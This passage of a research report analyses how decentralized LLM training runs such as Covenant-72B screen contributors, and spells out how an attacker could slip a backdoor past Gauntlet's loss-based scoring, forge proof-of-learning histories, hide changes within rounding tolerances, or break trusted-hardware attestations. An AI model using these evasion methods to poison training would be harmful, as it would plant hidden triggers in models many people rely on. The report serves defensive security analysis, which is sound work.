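A passes both tests. B's update is just as useful on random text, but B fails the comparison because the update came from A's text. C passes the comparison by luck but fails the loss test badly.

Luck can decide a single comparison, so Gauntlet averages each contributor's results over many rounds. If contributor A wins 90% of its comparisons and contributor B wins 50%, the average, μ, settles around 0.8 for A and 0 for B. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues made the rule stricter by giving a negative score to any contributor whose update helps more on random text than on its assigned text.

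A smarter cheat might copy most of another contributor's update and add a little training on their own assigned text. This could pass both tests with a fraction of the work, if the cheat can download the other update before the deadline.

### Ranking, synchronization and normalization

LossScores vary so much from round to round that they are hard to compare over time. The validator also can't test everyone, and in Gauntlet's first run it tested five contributors per round. It therefore ranks the contributors it tests by LossScore and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A contributor's overall score is its OpenSkill rating times μ. Only the top scorers, 15 in the first run, count toward the average, each with equal weight.

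The validator runs cheaper checks on more contributors. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the contributor must have an up-to-date model. To show this, it sends two numbers from each block of its parameters, N numbers in all:

SyncScore = (1 ÷ αN) · Σ |θ(validator) − θ(contributor)|

In the first run, every update moved each parameter up or down by exactly α, the learning rate, so the score is roughly the number of updates the contributor has missed. The limit was 3. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its previous value. A dishonest contributor can easily pass by keeping its model up to date, so the check mainly catches faults.

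The first run scaled every update to length 1 to limit the damage that oversized updates could do before their contributors' scores fell. Covenant-72B instead scaled updates relative to their median length.

Gauntlet also discourages people from splitting their hardware among many identities. It subtracts the lowest score from each identity's score and makes rewards proportional to the square of the result. If scores were proportional to computing power and the lowest were zero, one identity with ten chips would earn 10² = 100 shares, while ten identities with one chip each would earn only 10 in total. But the top scorers all have equal influence, so an attacker gains the most influence by running as many identities as can still reach the top group.

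The system depends on honest validators. Several of them put up money as a guarantee and combine their scores to set rewards, but only the one with the largest stake supplies the list of top contributors.

### How a backdoor can pass

Gauntlet tests whether a contributor used its assigned text, but not whether it used only that text. If a contributor spent 96% of its effort on the assigned text and the rest on poisoned text, its update would still lower the average loss and help more on the assigned text than on random text. Lidin and colleagues want contributors to process extra data and tune their own settings if this improves the model.

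The backdoor itself barely affects the score. Suppose its trigger occurs once per billion tokens of ordinary text and the validator tests 200,000 tokens. The chance that the sample contains the trigger is about 1 in 5,000. If it does, and the backdoor raises the loss by 10 on each of the next 50 tokens, the average loss rises by

50 × 10 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0025

In this invented case, an update that would otherwise have scored 0.004 would still get a positive score of 0.0015.

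Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to "peers whose malicious behavior is not detected by the incentive mechanism". Their simulations tested contributors who processed more data or fell behind, and neither case resembles a hidden attack.

### Random audits

Repeating a contributor's computation can reveal any departure from the instructions, including one that leaves the loss unchanged. But checking everything this way takes as much computing as the original work, which is why Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided it in SENTINEL.

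Audits of random samples, as in BTARD, are cheaper. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, works like this:

1. The trainer publishes a hash that fixes its record of the training, including checkpoints (saved copies of the model).
2. Only then does a random number determine which segments the verifier will check, so the trainer cannot prepare just those.
3. For each segment, the trainer reveals the starting parameters w, the text used and the final parameters w′. The verifier repeats the segment and gets ŵ.
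4. The verifier computes the error e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w‖ and rejects the run if any segment's error reaches a limit δ.

The error measures the discrepancy relative to the distance that honest training would have moved the model. A trainer that did nothing would have w′ = w and an error of exactly 1.

Audits are good at catching frequent cheating but often miss rare cheating. If 100 of 1,000 segments are false and the verifier checks 50, the trainer has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. With 10 false segments the chance is about 60%, and with one it is 95%. It is unknown whether a few false segments are enough to create a backdoor, but an attacker would prefer to use only a few.

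Covenant-72B would be awkward to audit this way. A checker would need the contributor's buffer of unsent changes and AdamW's two running averages, each of which has one number per model parameter. At 32 bits per number, these three lists take up 864 GB. Sending them would take more than 17 hours at the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed for uploads, while the training in one round took 20 minutes. Contributors could publish only hashes of the lists in most rounds and upload the lists themselves when selected for an audit, but audits would have to be rare.

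### Why honest results differ

Even honest contributors' computers can get different results from the same instructions, because computers round after each addition and may add the numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and different chips split them differently.

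One solution is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps, which produces identical results on different chips. RepOps increased the time needed to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on an A100 data-center chip and by 374% on a much smaller T4. The version in the paper handles only 32-bit numbers and one chip per contributor, whereas contributors to Covenant-72B needed at least eight chips each. *OPEN-1B* (2026) handles multiple chips by having a single device repeat each chip's work in turn and add up the gradients in the original order.

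*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a graphics chip's exact rounding on an ordinary processor, without changing the contributor's software. It matched every result in tests on large matrix multiplications. However, the checker must know which chip the contributor used, and an ordinary processor would be far too slow to repeat a whole training round for a large model.

Other methods accept small differences. In SciCheck, verifiers repeat segments of their own honest run, note the largest error, and set the tolerance δ somewhat above it. *TAO* (2025) sets separate limits for each type of operation, based partly on theory and partly on measured errors. Tolerances let contributors use their normal, fast software, but they also let attackers make small changes undetected. *Hawkeye* warns that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes among the rounding differences. Nobody has shown that a backdoor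 would be small enough to hide there, but the small-shift attack on robust aggregation worked on the same principle.

### Forged proofs of learning

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was an early attempt to check training without repeating all of it. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data it used in between. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the k steps, and accepts the next checkpoint if it lies within a distance δ of the result. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain suspiciously large jumps.

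Zhang and colleagues found a way around this. A forger who already has the final model can invent a starting point and place checkpoints on a straight line between the two, each less than δ from the next. The forger then alters the training data so that training on it hardly changes the model. The verifier's result stays near the previous checkpoint, and so also near the next one.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this forgery works only if k and δ are large, so the verifier can prevent it by choosing small values. But they also found forgeries that work across different settings and take much less computation. One weakness is that the verifier checks the largest changes, so a forger can include a few large, genuine changes and fake the smaller ones.

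Choosing segments at random after the trainer has published its hash, as SciCheck does, removes that weakness but does not solve the problem of tolerance. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still describes repeating part of the training as useful for checking declared runs, but combines it with further constraints to rule out forged training histories.

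The organizer of a decentralized run has an advantage over these verifiers because it knows the shared model at the start of every round and can require a result before the next one. A contributor therefore cannot make up a training history afterwards, but can still submit a false result and hope to avoid an audit.

### Refereed disputes in Verde

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, designed Verde so that even a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement. Two or more contributors do the same work:

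1. Each contributor sends a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, both contributors send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread evenly over the work. The referee finds where they first disagree, and the contributors repeat that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints until only one training step remains.
3. The contributors send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
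4. The referee checks the inputs, repeats the operation if necessary, and rejects the contributor that got it wrong.

For a job of 8,000 steps, the dispute narrows to 400 steps, then 20, then one. The contributors repeat about 5% of their work, and the referee repeats a single operation. With RepOps, rounding differences cannot cause a dispute, so the check needs no error tolerance that a dishonest contributor could exploit.

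The result is guaranteed to be correct if at least one contributor assigned to the job is honest, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But two dishonest contributors who submit the same false result never trigger a dispute. If a quarter of all contributors are working together and the organizer picks pairs at random, this could happen for about 6% of jobs. Using three contributors per job reduces it to about 1.6%. In a permissionless run, attackers can use Sybil identities to raise their share well above a quarter.

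Verde's main drawback is the duplicate work. Two contributors who each take 67% longer use about 3.3 times as much computing as one contributor with normal software. Verde also rejects any change to the instructions, even one that improves the model, whereas Gauntlet rewards improvements. Gauntlet's flexibility helps get the most out of contributors' hardware, but it also lets them add hidden training.

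### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the owner cannot read or change its contents. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software loaded there. An organizer could accept updates only from computers whose attestations show that they are running its training program, and would not need to repeat any of their work to check it.

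Confidential computing is fast enough for practical use. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it made training on eight B200 chips take 10–13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Nearly all of the extra time went into encrypting traffic between the chips. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, not security.

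Security is a serious problem when the attacker owns the machine. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used less than $1,000 of second-hand parts to build a device that records traffic between a server's memory and processor. The memory encryption always gives the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover an Intel chip's secret signing key, which let them forge attestations. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting another computer's attestation while their own ran without protection.

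Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect servers to be in guarded data centers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine. In a decentralized run, the host is the contributor the organizer wants to check.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes certificates that show which organization manages a particular processor, arguing that it is unrealistic to wait for better hardware. Checking a certificate takes about 5 milliseconds. The certificates would work well for a whitelisted run among universities or cloud companies, but they don't suit a permissionless run, because it would have to exclude everyone whose computer no trusted organization vouches for.

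Protected hardware can also check work done on ordinary hardware. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary graphics chip does the training and a protected processor repeats the gradient computation for randomly chosen steps. The protected processor is so much slower that these checks have to be rare, so, as with other random audits, an attacker's tampering may go undetected if it falls on an unchecked step.

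### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation followed its instructions without anyone having to repeat it or trust the hardware. The proof is short and, in many systems, takes less than a second to check. Producing it takes far more work than the computation itself, at least 10,000 times as much according to Arun and colleagues.

Kaizen, one of the systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. Covenant-72B has about 7,100 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion, one step would take 73 days to prove, and one contributor's 30 steps would take six years. This estimate is crude because the models and batch sizes differ, but no plausible correction would make the method practical for training Covenant-72B.

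Fine-tuning is a more realistic starting point, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), because often only a small adapter changes.

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model, an auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. The proof takes an estimated 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These estimates are totals of separately measured operations for 512 tokens, not timings of a complete proof.

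This is valuable when a company wants to keep its model secret. It helps much less in a run like Covenant-72B, where the validator has the model and every update and can measure the loss itself. The validator still lacks evidence of how a contributor produced its update, but proving that takes far too much computation for now.

### Deposits and patient attackers

Organizers can make cheating unprofitable by requiring a deposit, or stake, that contributors lose if a check catches them. Let p be the chance of detection in a round, R the reward and D the deposit. Let s be the money saved by skipping work, and B whatever else the attacker gains from a successful attack. Honesty then pays better if

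p · (R + D) > s + (1 − p) · B

If a contributor can save $80 of computing by cheating in a round that pays $100, gains nothing else from it, and has a 5% chance of being caught, a deposit of more than $1,500 makes cheating unprofitable. For an attacker who saves no computing but would gain $1 million from a backdoor, the deposit would have to be about $19 million, which few honest contributors could afford.

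*AME* (2026), a proposal for sharing revenue among contributors to AI models, adds a reputation score that raises a contributor's future income, so a cheat risks losing that income as well as the deposit. Reputation works well against people who want to keep earning, but not against someone who plans to attack once and leave. An attacker can work honestly for most of the run, use the rewards to cover the deposit, and plant a backdoor near the end.

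No deposit is large enough to deter an attacker if p is close to zero, as it may be for a backdoor under Gauntlet. The attacker might get the money back before anyone discovers the trigger. Holding deposits for a year or two after the run would help if the organizer kept all the updates and could identify which one caused the backdoor.

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) describes a blockchain that rewards model training. Contributors publish a compressed copy of the updated model, and verifiers check that it has a lower loss than the previous version, then compare one randomly chosen piece of the full model with the compressed copy. Orlicki estimates that checking takes 10 to 100 times less computation than training, but acknowledges that checking a single piece is unlikely to reveal a careful forgery. A 175-billion-parameter model has about 70,000 pieces of 10 MB each, so a single false piece has about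 a 1 in 70,000 chance of being selected. A backdoored model could also pass without any forgery, because its loss really would be lower.

Penalties can also fall on honest contributors. A check that wrongly accuses an honest contributor in 0.1% of rounds has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 rounds. Raising the check's tolerance reduces false accusations but makes cheating easier. *DeRelayL* (2026), which uses deposits and rewards the best-performing models, acknowledges that a lazy participant may still rank highly by luck.

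Bans have little effect in a permissionless run if the attacker can return under a new identity, so how hard it is to get a new identity matters more than the ban. There is little evidence of how such penalties work in practice. *MAGNET* (2026), for example, describes a system of rewards and penalties that had been built but not yet tried on a public network with hostile participants.

### Correct computation and safe models

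Audits, Verde, trusted hardware and proofs of training all test whether a contributor followed its instructions. Like robust aggregation, they cannot detect poison that was already in the assigned text. The table shows how each method handles three problems.

| Method | Skipped or copied work | Poisoned text added by a contributor | Poison already in the assigned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Usually detects it | May well miss it | Misses it |
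| Random audits | Detect it in the rounds they cover | Detect it in the rounds they cover, if it exceeds the tolerance | Miss it |
| Verde | Detects it if one contributor per job is honest | Detects it if one contributor per job is honest | Misses it |
| Trusted hardware | Prevents it unless the owner breaks the protection | Prevents it unless the owner breaks the protection | Misses it |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Detects it, at an impractical cost | Detects it, at an impractical cost | Misses it |

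Proofs about the finished model cover only the tests that someone thought to run. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

If checking worked perfectly, a decentralized run would be about as safe as training on the same text in a single data center. The organizer, like any other developer, would still have to screen the text and test the finished model for dangerous behavior.

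## What live training runs have shown

Organizers of live runs have used few of these checks. Some approve contributors beforehand, and some test submissions with a method that needs little compute. The table lists six runs, roughly from the most closed to the most open.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Contributors | Who may join | Hardware | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once | Approved contributors | Eight H100 chips each | Approval before joining |
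| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion so far, 20 trillion planned | — | Approved contributors | Data-center servers | Witnesses confirm that results arrive |
| Pluralis's open run | 7.5 billion | — | Over 1,700 graphics cards | Anyone whom an "authorizer" admits | Consumer graphics cards | A weak check of the software |
| Templar's first run | 1.2 billion | — | Up to 15 updates per round | Anyone | No set requirement | Gauntlet |
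| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 identities | Anyone with the hardware | Eight B200 chips each | Gauntlet, and scaling of oversized updates |
| CrowdGPT | 0.66 billion | None in the published weights | — | Anyone | Home computers | None described in the model card |

The order would change if the runs were ranked by the price of taking part. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says that renting the equipment for one Covenant-72B contributor costs about $50 an hour, and calls that run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, builds a competing system. Pluralis's run had a gatekeeper, but contributors could take part with a gaming graphics card.

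### Runs with approved contributors

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on graphics cards on several continents using an open-source version of DiLoCo, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Contributors computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 local steps, then exchanged updates for about 8 minutes. Prime Intellect rounded the numbers in each pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8, which cut the messages to a quarter of their size with no visible effect on the loss.

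The run is good evidence that training can work over slow network links, but it was a poor test of the risk from hostile contributors because early participants had to rent chips that Prime Intellect had selected.

By its own account, Nous Research also began Consilience with approved contributors because its witnesses check whether results have arrived, but not whether they are correct. A coordinator program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and supplies the random numbers that decide who trains on which text. Some contributors also act as witnesses, who use a Bloom filter to record which results have arrived. A Bloom filter is a compact record that occasionally lists a missing item as present.

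Nous Research proposes checking correctness by having two contributors do the same work and comparing their results. Results from honest contributors still differ slightly, partly because of rounding and partly because each contributor decides what to send from its own, slightly different copy of the model. The proposal therefore combines three measures of similarity: how far the two sets of entries overlap, how large the total difference is, and in how many positions they disagree. An attacker could pass any one of these checks alone. For example, shuffling the entries leaves the overlap unchanged.

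Nous Research describes a practical version as "still an open problem" and says only experiments can show how far an attacker could steer a run with slightly altered results. Until then, training runs have to rely mainly on approval.

### Pluralis's run on gaming cards

The Pluralis run used many more machines, with far less control over them. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes a pipeline with several contributors at each stage. Separate machines called trainers send batches of text through the stages, giving more batches to faster contributors.

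Pluralis at first put newcomers at the front of the queue so that trainers could measure their speed. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving then slowed the whole run, so Pluralis moved newcomers to the back. As a side effect, this limits what a hostile newcomer can do right away, but an attacker who waited and had a fast GPU would handle more than an average share of the batches.

Ordinary faults were a constant problem. Machines dropped out while exchanging gradients, and sometimes a contributor averaged with only 10% of its peers. Retrying every failed exchange would have taken too long, so Pluralis let the copies drift apart and averaged a small part of their parameters every five steps. Contributors could also join with layers up to five rounds out of date. With so many honest faults, a check strict enough to catch a careful attacker would probably also ban many honest contributors.

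The number of machines per stage is another concern. Pluralis gave up one averaging method partly because the method assumed 50 to 100 machines per stage, and the live run had far fewer. The run probably also fell short of SENTINEL's formula, which requires about 47 contributors per stage in a 16-stage run if a quarter of them are malicious.

According to Snewin, the only verification was a "weak form" that checks the integrity of the contributor's code. A newcomer also downloads its layers, about 2.4 GB, from a peer already in the run, so it has to trust that peer unless someone verifies the copy.

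### Who took part in Covenant-72B

Templar's 1.2-billion-parameter run was the first live use of Gauntlet, which scores updates by their effect on the loss. Covenant-72B applied the same system to a model 60 times larger and is still the most informative example of a large permissionless run.

In an average round, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and 16.9 of the updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues used at most 20 updates per round and kept a few contributors in reserve to replace any who left. The reserve probably explains only part of the gap. They also excluded updates that failed a check, looked poor, or seemed to be copied. They do not say how many they excluded for each reason, so the average of 7.5 unused updates per round does not show how much cheating occurred.

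The paper counts at least 70 identities over the whole run and treats this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity on the Bittensor blockchain can pass from one owner to another. But one person can also register several identities, so the number of independent participants could be below 70.

This matters because buying influence was fairly cheap. An attacker could fill half of the 20 places with ten contributors, whose equipment would cost $12,000 a day at $50 an hour each. Rewards would cover some of that cost. All ten would have to score well in Gauntlet, but they might still do so while adding a little poison.

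BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous "miners on home internet connections", but each used eight B200 GPUs, which few people have at home. The connection speeds may have been in the home range, since Lidin and colleagues capped them at 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads in their measurements. With 20 contributors, exchanging updates took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 managed about 82% with a model a seventh of the size.

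### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with the two earlier decentralized models and with two trained in ordinary data centers, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2. The figures are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
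|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science facts) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
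| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. This is a respectable result, because it was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for K2 and 2 trillion for LLaMA-2-70B. The comparison was not controlled, since the text and training recipes also differed. The last phase of Covenant-72B's pretraining used a mixture that was about 27% instruction data. This phase improved its results on more complex tasks and may account for some of its lead on MMLU.

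The gap between Covenant-72B and the earlier decentralized models is much wider. Consilience's MMLU score matches random guessing among four options, though its developers had completed only about 6% of the planned training.

The fine-tuned chat version of Covenant-72B scored 64.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 40.7% for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B and 45.5% for that of K2. It scored 63.9% on school mathematics problems, well below K2's 79.0%.

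These comparisons set a low bar for 2026, since Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and K2 followed in 2024. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026". The chat version solved 26.3% of MATH, a set of competition problems that leading models could almost completely solve by 2025. Covenant-72B shows that strangers can build a large, usable model together, but at a level that the leading companies passed years ago.

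### CrowdGPT's starting weights

CrowdGPT is open to people with ordinary computers, and its initial parameters are unusually easy to verify. They are generated randomly from a fixed seed, so anyone can reproduce them, and participants can use published checksums to check that their download is unaltered.

A backdoor would arrive later, in the updates, and CrowdGPT's model card does not describe how the project screens updates or who decides which ones count. The card also gives two conflicting parameter counts, 657,787,392 and about 502 million. The listed layer sizes add up to the first, while the stated file size of about 1 GB fits the second. The error is small, but participants who want to check what they are training will depend on such documentation.

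### Bigger models since March 2026

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz says it is, to his knowledge, the largest such run over the open internet. But Macrocosmos stopped it to save money after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. That is a thousandth of the text used to train Covenant-72B and roughly one seven-hundredth of the computation. At the reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second, matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take almost four years.

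Macrocosmos trained without outside volunteers, on 48 A100 chips that it rented in five US data centers and arranged as three copies of a 16-stage pipeline. The run reached about 65% of the speed the same chips would have had in one place, because a compression method cut the activations passed between stages from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. The run tested pipeline engineering, and Macrocosmos lists mixed hardware, interruptible machines and untrusted contributors as later steps.

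BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the group now running the part of the Bittensor network formerly used for Covenant-72B, under the name Teutonic, had announced a permissionless training run in May for a trillion-parameter model. The announcement does not show that a model of that size can be trained this way, and BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, was doubtful about the schedule.

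### What stayed in a few hands

Organizers made most of the decisions even in the open runs. The table compares Covenant-72B with Consilience, which admitted fewer people but gave them more of the tasks.

| Task | Covenant-72B | Consilience |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the text | Covenant AI | Nous Research |
| Supplying the text | Covenant AI, from its own storage | A server, or each contributor's own copy |
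| Writing the software | Covenant AI | Nous Research |
| Selecting updates | A validator | Witnesses and a coordinator program |
| Passing updates on | Storage accounts at Cloudflare | Mostly direct connections between contributors |
| Saving the shared model | Covenant AI published the checkpoints | Contributors upload checkpoints or pass them to newcomers |
| Final tuning | Covenant AI, on its own | Nous Research planned a second version, tuned on better text |

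Covenant AI also changed the training rules during the run, and contributors accepted the changes. Around 80,000 local steps in, fewer people were participating than expected, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to leave time for the planned amount of text. At about 110,000 steps the loss leveled off, and the team reduced the size of the shared update from 1 to 0.65. Every contributor had to apply the same value to keep the copies of the model matched.

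Sabotage through small shifts to the model can make the loss level off, but so can ordinary noise. Noise is the more likely explanation here because the second change, to smaller steps, helped. Smaller steps reduce the effect of noise but do little against a constant push in one direction.

Central control of the final fine-tuning has advantages for safety, because the company can test the model and try to remove unwanted behavior before releasing it. Covenant AI's fine-tuning data covered conversation, programming, mathematics and agent tasks, but Lidin and colleagues do not list refusals of harmful requests among the categories. Covenant AI also published the model from before fine-tuning, along with intermediate versions, so anyone can use a version that was not fine-tuned.

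### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant-72B also depended on Bittensor, the blockchain network that paid its contributors. Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to one kind of work, and rewards the people who do that work with new tokens, called emissions. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, the company was building three linked platforms there: Templar for pretraining, Basilica for renting out computing power and Grail for reinforcement learning.

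Covenant AI left the network on April 9, 2026, a month after announcing the finished model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, against Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder. Three people jointly control upgrades to the network, but Dare said Steeves effectively controls all three and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

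Steeves disputed most of this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he could not suspend emissions and had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said that he had stopped Dare from deleting posts, but only temporarily, and that he did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controls the three-person group.

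Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. But Steeves said in his defense that his token sales changed the subnets' emissions in the same way as anyone else's would. If so, any large holder can influence a training run by selling tokens, which reduces the pay of a subnet's contributors without any change to the software or the model. Honest contributors may then leave first, since someone who wants to plant a backdoor has a reason to stay.

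Stake also matters inside Gauntlet, because the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of updates that enter the model. BlockEden.xyz reports that about 70% of all Bittensor tokens remained staked during the dispute. This suggests that most holders stayed calm, but it does not show how many holders there are. For a run's safety, the important question is which validator on that subnet has the largest stake.

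The network survived the departure. According to BlockEden.xyz, community members restarted all three subnets from the public code without a central operator, and subnet 3, where Covenant-72B had run, became Teutonic. The training system therefore no longer depends on the company that built it. That is reassuring for contributors, but the people maintaining the safeguards may not be the ones who designed them.

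Steeves responded by proposing that subnet owners lock up tokens for months or years in return for votes and ownership rights. These would shrink over time unless the owners locked up more. The proposal would make it costly for an owner to leave suddenly, but BlockEden.xyz points out that it would also shift power to whoever can afford to lock up the most.

### Attacks on record

Attackers have targeted live runs. Macrocosmos opened its training system, IOTA, to everyone in June 2025, with a planned model of 15 billion parameters in five stages. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" from overload and attacks. He does not describe the attacks or say how much of the failure they caused. Macrocosmos cut the model to 1.5 billion parameters and three stages, and ran more than 700 controlled experiments from August 2025 to April 2026.

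IOTA's failure was easy to notice because the system stopped working, which a successful backdoor would not cause. Covenant-72B's falling loss and good test scores rule out severe damage, but the model could still have a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks. Lidin and colleagues report no tests for a hidden trigger.

It is also hard to tell how much Gauntlet affected the result, because nobody knows how many contributors tried to cheat, if any did. In a laboratory experiment, researchers know which machines are malicious and can compare the outcome with a clean run. Covenant AI had no second 72-billion-parameter run with only trusted contributors for comparison.

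Attackers may also have had little reason to try. A backdoor is most useful to an attacker in a model that many people use for important work, and models at the level of 2023 are unlikely to be used much for such work in 2026. Finding no attacks on these models would therefore be weak evidence that a more capable one would not be attacked.

An organizer could get better evidence by attacking its own run. It could secretly enroll a few contributors, have them train on text that pairs a rare phrase with a harmless response, and check whether the validator rejects their updates and whether the phrase triggers the response in the finished model. Harmless backdoors like these, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for research, would test a permissionless run's screening under real conditions.

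## Estimates of how large volunteer training can grow

An attacker gains more from corrupting a capable model than a weak one, and regulators have more reason to worry about capable models. The capability of decentralized models depends on how much computing their organizers can gather and how much capability a given amount of computing produces.

### Covenant-72B's training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, an ordinary language model needs about six FLOP per parameter: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and twice as much work to calculate the gradient. Covenant-72B therefore took

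6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Two larger amounts matter for regulation, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. They are about 21 and 208 times as large.

The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that each contributor did about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 21-minute round, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 contributors, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 2,900. Covenant-72B used updates from an average of 17 contributors per round.

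### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while the largest ordinary runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

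log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be 2031. But it doubts that the trend can last that long.

Bandwidth is not the main reason. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to save bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have allowed a model 8 times as large. Larger models also need more text, so this means 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while the chips keep working could add another factor of 4:

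6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Getting enough chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI counted AI chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and the largest data center had less than 2% of that total. Many of the other chips may be idle at times, but a decentralized project would have to persuade their owners to lend them or rent them out. The richest AI companies have little reason to join, because they can build data centers that train more efficiently.

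The growth rate is also a weaker guide to future growth than it seems. Dividing 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the 600,000-fold growth gives a starting point of 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one Covenant-72B contributor could do in about four minutes. Much of the growth since then probably came from projects moving from demonstrations to training runs on serious hardware, which they can only do once.

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their current growth could therefore last 3 to 6 years. That duration looks like a mistake. At the current rate of 20 times a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and 5,000 in 2.8 years. Three to six years would fit growth of about 4 times a year, which is the rate at which the gap between decentralized and ordinary runs was closing. The correction makes it even less likely that decentralized runs catch up, because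 they would reach their limit sooner. After 2.8 years, the largest ordinary runs would have grown almost a hundredfold and would still be about 20 times larger than the largest decentralized runs.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin

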